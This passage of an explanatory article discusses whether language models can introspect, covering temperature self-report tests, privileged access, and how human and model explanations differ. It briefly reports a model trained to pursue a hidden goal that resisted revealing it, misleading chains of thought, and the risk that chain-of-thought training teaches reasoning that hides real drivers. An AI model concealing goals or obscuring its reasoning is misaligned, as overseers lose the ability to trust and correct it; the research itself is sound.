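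They also tested the temperature case on four newer models from OpenAI and Google. The models almost always reported a high temperature when told to write a crazy sentence and a low one when told to write a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

The models did not introspect by this stricter definition. But temperature is a poor test of introspection, because it affects how words are picked from the model's probabilities and a model has no direct access to the setting. The failure is therefore weak evidence about states that a model does represent internally, such as the concepts in Lindsey's planted-word experiments.

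The stricter definition suits the practical question better, because asking the model adds nothing if an outsider can learn as much from the text as the model can. That definition also fits how philosophers use the term for people. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can feel without observing their own behaviour.

Researchers still disagree about whether models have privileged access. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) says that its results neither support nor refute such access in models without extra training. It does report a moderate overlap between the components that a model uses to detect a planted signal and those that help it report signals that arise naturally. Without this overlap, a sceptic could say that planted concepts test only a model's ability to notice that something is abnormal.

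### How people and models differ

People and models can both produce explanations from general knowledge of what usually causes what, so a fluent and plausible explanation from either is weak evidence of access to the real cause.

General knowledge about people is more likely to be right about a person than about a model. Someone who adds 36 and 59 and says they carried the 1 may well have done so, even if they are repeating what they learned at school. A model that gives the same explanation is describing how people add, and it is a different kind of system. Human explanations should fit a model best where it has learned to imitate human preferences, such as a liking for larger flats, and worst where it has developed its own methods.

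People's and models' explanations also go wrong for different reasons. People can lose track of what they chose. A model can usually reread its earlier words, but it may still have no record of the computation that produced them.

According to Carruthers, people infer their own thoughts from inner speech. A model's chain of thought resembles that speech, except that researchers can read it, delete it or change it. This makes it useful to outsiders, but it also means that a model rereading its reasoning has no privileged access to it, because researchers can read the same text.

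Researchers can also study a model in ways they can't study a person, such as returning it to the same state and changing one word, or recording and altering its internal activity. The closest equivalents in choice blindness research are pupil recordings and brain scans, which reveal far less. Anthropic describes a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. It was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers found signs of it in the model's internal activity.

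This kind of inspection is still slow. Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding the traces from a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human work, while a chain of thought can run to thousands of words. The company also warned that a chain of thought is sometimes misleading and can be very convincing even when the model has made it up.

Researchers can also improve a model's explanations through training, by giving it preferences whose weights they know and rewarding it for reporting those weights accurately. People seldom get such feedback, because nobody can tell them the true weights behind their choices. Plunkett and colleagues hope this training could also make chains of thought more faithful. They note that many researchers consider it unsafe to train a model directly on its chain of thought, because the model could learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable but hides what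 drives its answers.
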